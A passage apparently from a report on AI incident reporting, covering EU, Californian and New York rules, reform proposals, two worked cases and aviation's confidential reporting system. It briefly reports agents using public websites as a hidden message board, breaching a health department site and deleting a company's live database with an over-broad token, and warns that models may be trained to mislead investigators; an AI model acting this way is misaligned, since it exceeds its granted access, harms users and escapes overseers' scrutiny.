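Companies that supply high-risk AI systems will have to report an incident to a national authority as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or disrupted infrastructure. A business that uses a high-risk system must tell the supplier first. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties for most high-risk systems until 2 December 2027.

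Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This reporting duty is the one most relevant to assistants, but it leaves out much that people would want to know. On 5 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. Hennis argues that the event fits none of the four outcomes that define a serious incident, which seems right, although no regulator has ruled on it. Mengesha and colleagues add that nobody is required to combine or publish the reports that authorities do receive.

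California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are narrower. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they apply to a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. The RAISE Act's duties begin in 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports. Since then, members of the US Congress have introduced H.R. 9333, which McGregor describes as a path towards federal reporting. After an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that will require rapid reports.

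The public has a small part in these schemes. California's law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but a wrong dose for one patient would fall far below that threshold. In the EU, people can complain to a national authority if they believe a company has broken the AI Act, which is different from reporting an assistant's mistake. Users still have no official place to send incident reports about ordinary failures.

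In October, Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) proposed changes to New York's approach. The state's RAISE Act covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that risk depends more on how independently a system acts, where people deploy it and which tools it can use. A cheap model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than an expensive one that only answers questions.

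They also want reports from all the organisations that supply and deploy AI, because the developer of an open model, which others can download and run, may never learn of an incident. They call for common standards for reporting and investigating incidents, and rules on conflicts of interest. Because the Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, they recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

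Their proposal would help with failures inside a hospital or shop that has deployed somebody else's model. It would also help with failures that only the customer sees if the chain extended to the customer. Matias and Zhang also warn that training can reward some models for misleading investigators, which is another reason to collect evidence from outside the model, such as receipts, logs and witness accounts.

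McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because governments have long experience collecting them and companies object less. This may be the easiest route politically, but it would delay collecting reports of the failures that users are best placed to report, most of which involve no attacker.

### Two failures followed through the sources

These rules produce very different results for a quiet failure, such as the invented medicine schedule, and a dramatic one, such as the Cursor coding agent's nine-second deletion of a database and its backups at a company called PocketOS. The agent was doing a routine task when it used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also gave it power over the company's live systems.

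| Source | PocketOS deletion | Doubled medicine dose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Recorded as incident 1469 | Could qualify, but only if someone publishes an account |
| AIAAIC | Fits the definition | Does not fit unless it becomes public |
| OECD monitor | Can enter through news coverage | Absent without news coverage |
| Complaint or support-group file | The company can complain to its suppliers | The daughter can complain to the developer or a consumer agency |
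| EU AI Act | Depends on whether the lost data counts as serious harm to property | Below the line unless the mother suffers serious harm |
| California and New York | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| Designed user collection | Agent's log, token permissions and attempts at recovery | Letter, schedule, conversation and pharmacist's account |

The medicine case could meet all the AI Incident Database's criteria except the one for evidence. It is a specific event, the assistant's error caused it, and physical danger counts as harm. If the daughter described it in a public post and attached the schedule, editors could accept it, although they would probably prefer a second source.

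The same error would be harder to classify if nobody had taken the extra tablets. If the pharmacist had stopped the first double dose, the database's editors could record a near miss, because an outsider had prevented the harm. If the daughter had corrected the schedule before breakfast, they would probably treat it as a wrong answer that nobody relied on. If she had found the error because the assistant told her to check the letter, they might conclude that a built-in safeguard had worked.

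Even if the mother had suffered a serious bleed, a legal duty to report it would not guarantee a report, because the developer would first have to learn of the injury and connect it with the conversation. The developer might well depend on the daughter for that information.

Quiet failures sometimes reach the databases. The OECD monitor includes Claude's deletion of a year's lecture notes, even though their owner, University of Chicago law professor William Baude, recovered the files. A student who lost and recovered a term's notes in the same way would be much less likely to make the news.

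### What aviation shows about getting people to report

Aviation is the best-known model for collecting reports of failures that would otherwise stay private. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain near Dulles airport, outside Washington. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Weeks later, in December, a TWA crew approaching Dulles misunderstood a similar instruction and hit the same mountain, and all 92 people on board died.

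The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for it, but the space agency NASA has received the reports since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can describe anything that seemed unsafe, including their own mistakes. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will usually not impose a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

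These rules remove reasons for staying silent. Pilots do not have to admit mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences, and they can benefit personally from reporting. NASA also publishes a newsletter based on the reports, so that people can see that someone reads them.

McGregor argues that AI needs the same blameless culture, and that companies currently have good reason to avoid it. A detailed record of how a product hurt someone may become evidence against the company in court. This concern has grown since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction. McGregor suggests that a company's lawyers turn internal incident records into engineering requirements without increasing its liability. That might make products safer, but outsiders would still not see the incidents.

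Like pilots, people who use assistants at work fear being punished for reporting their mistakes. A lawyer who filed an invented citation or a nurse who trusted a faulty summary might be disciplined for admitting it. They are more likely to report to an independent body that removes their names, especially if employers and professional regulators agree not to punish honest mistakes. In slides prepared for a US government workshop, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) suggests a mandatory federal repository of first-hand, validated reports. A legal duty to report might produce more reports from companies, but employees who fear punishment would still need protection.

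Most private users have no licence to lose, so immunity would matter less to them. As the SketchUp study showed, they tend to blame themselves or decide that a problem is too small to mention. Canadian patients who reported side effects heard nothing back, and Brooks got no useful reply. For them, the most valuable parts of the aviation system are probably the assurance that they are not being judged and the evidence that reports lead to action. A collector could send each reporter a short note with the report's category and whether the developer had confirmed or fixed the fault.

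Users also need to know that the service exists. Pilots learn about theirs as part of the job, but Longpre and colleagues found that even many researchers who look for flaws in AI systems did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. A link inside the assistant would reach far more people, as long as it led to an independent form rather than back to the chatbot. Pharmacists, teachers and support groups could give the same link to people harmed by an assistant they never used.

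The aviation reporting system still cannot establish how often an event occurs, because its reports are voluntary, and NASA warns against using them for that purpose. Investigators use the reports to find hazards, then measure those hazards with radar records, flight data and inspections.
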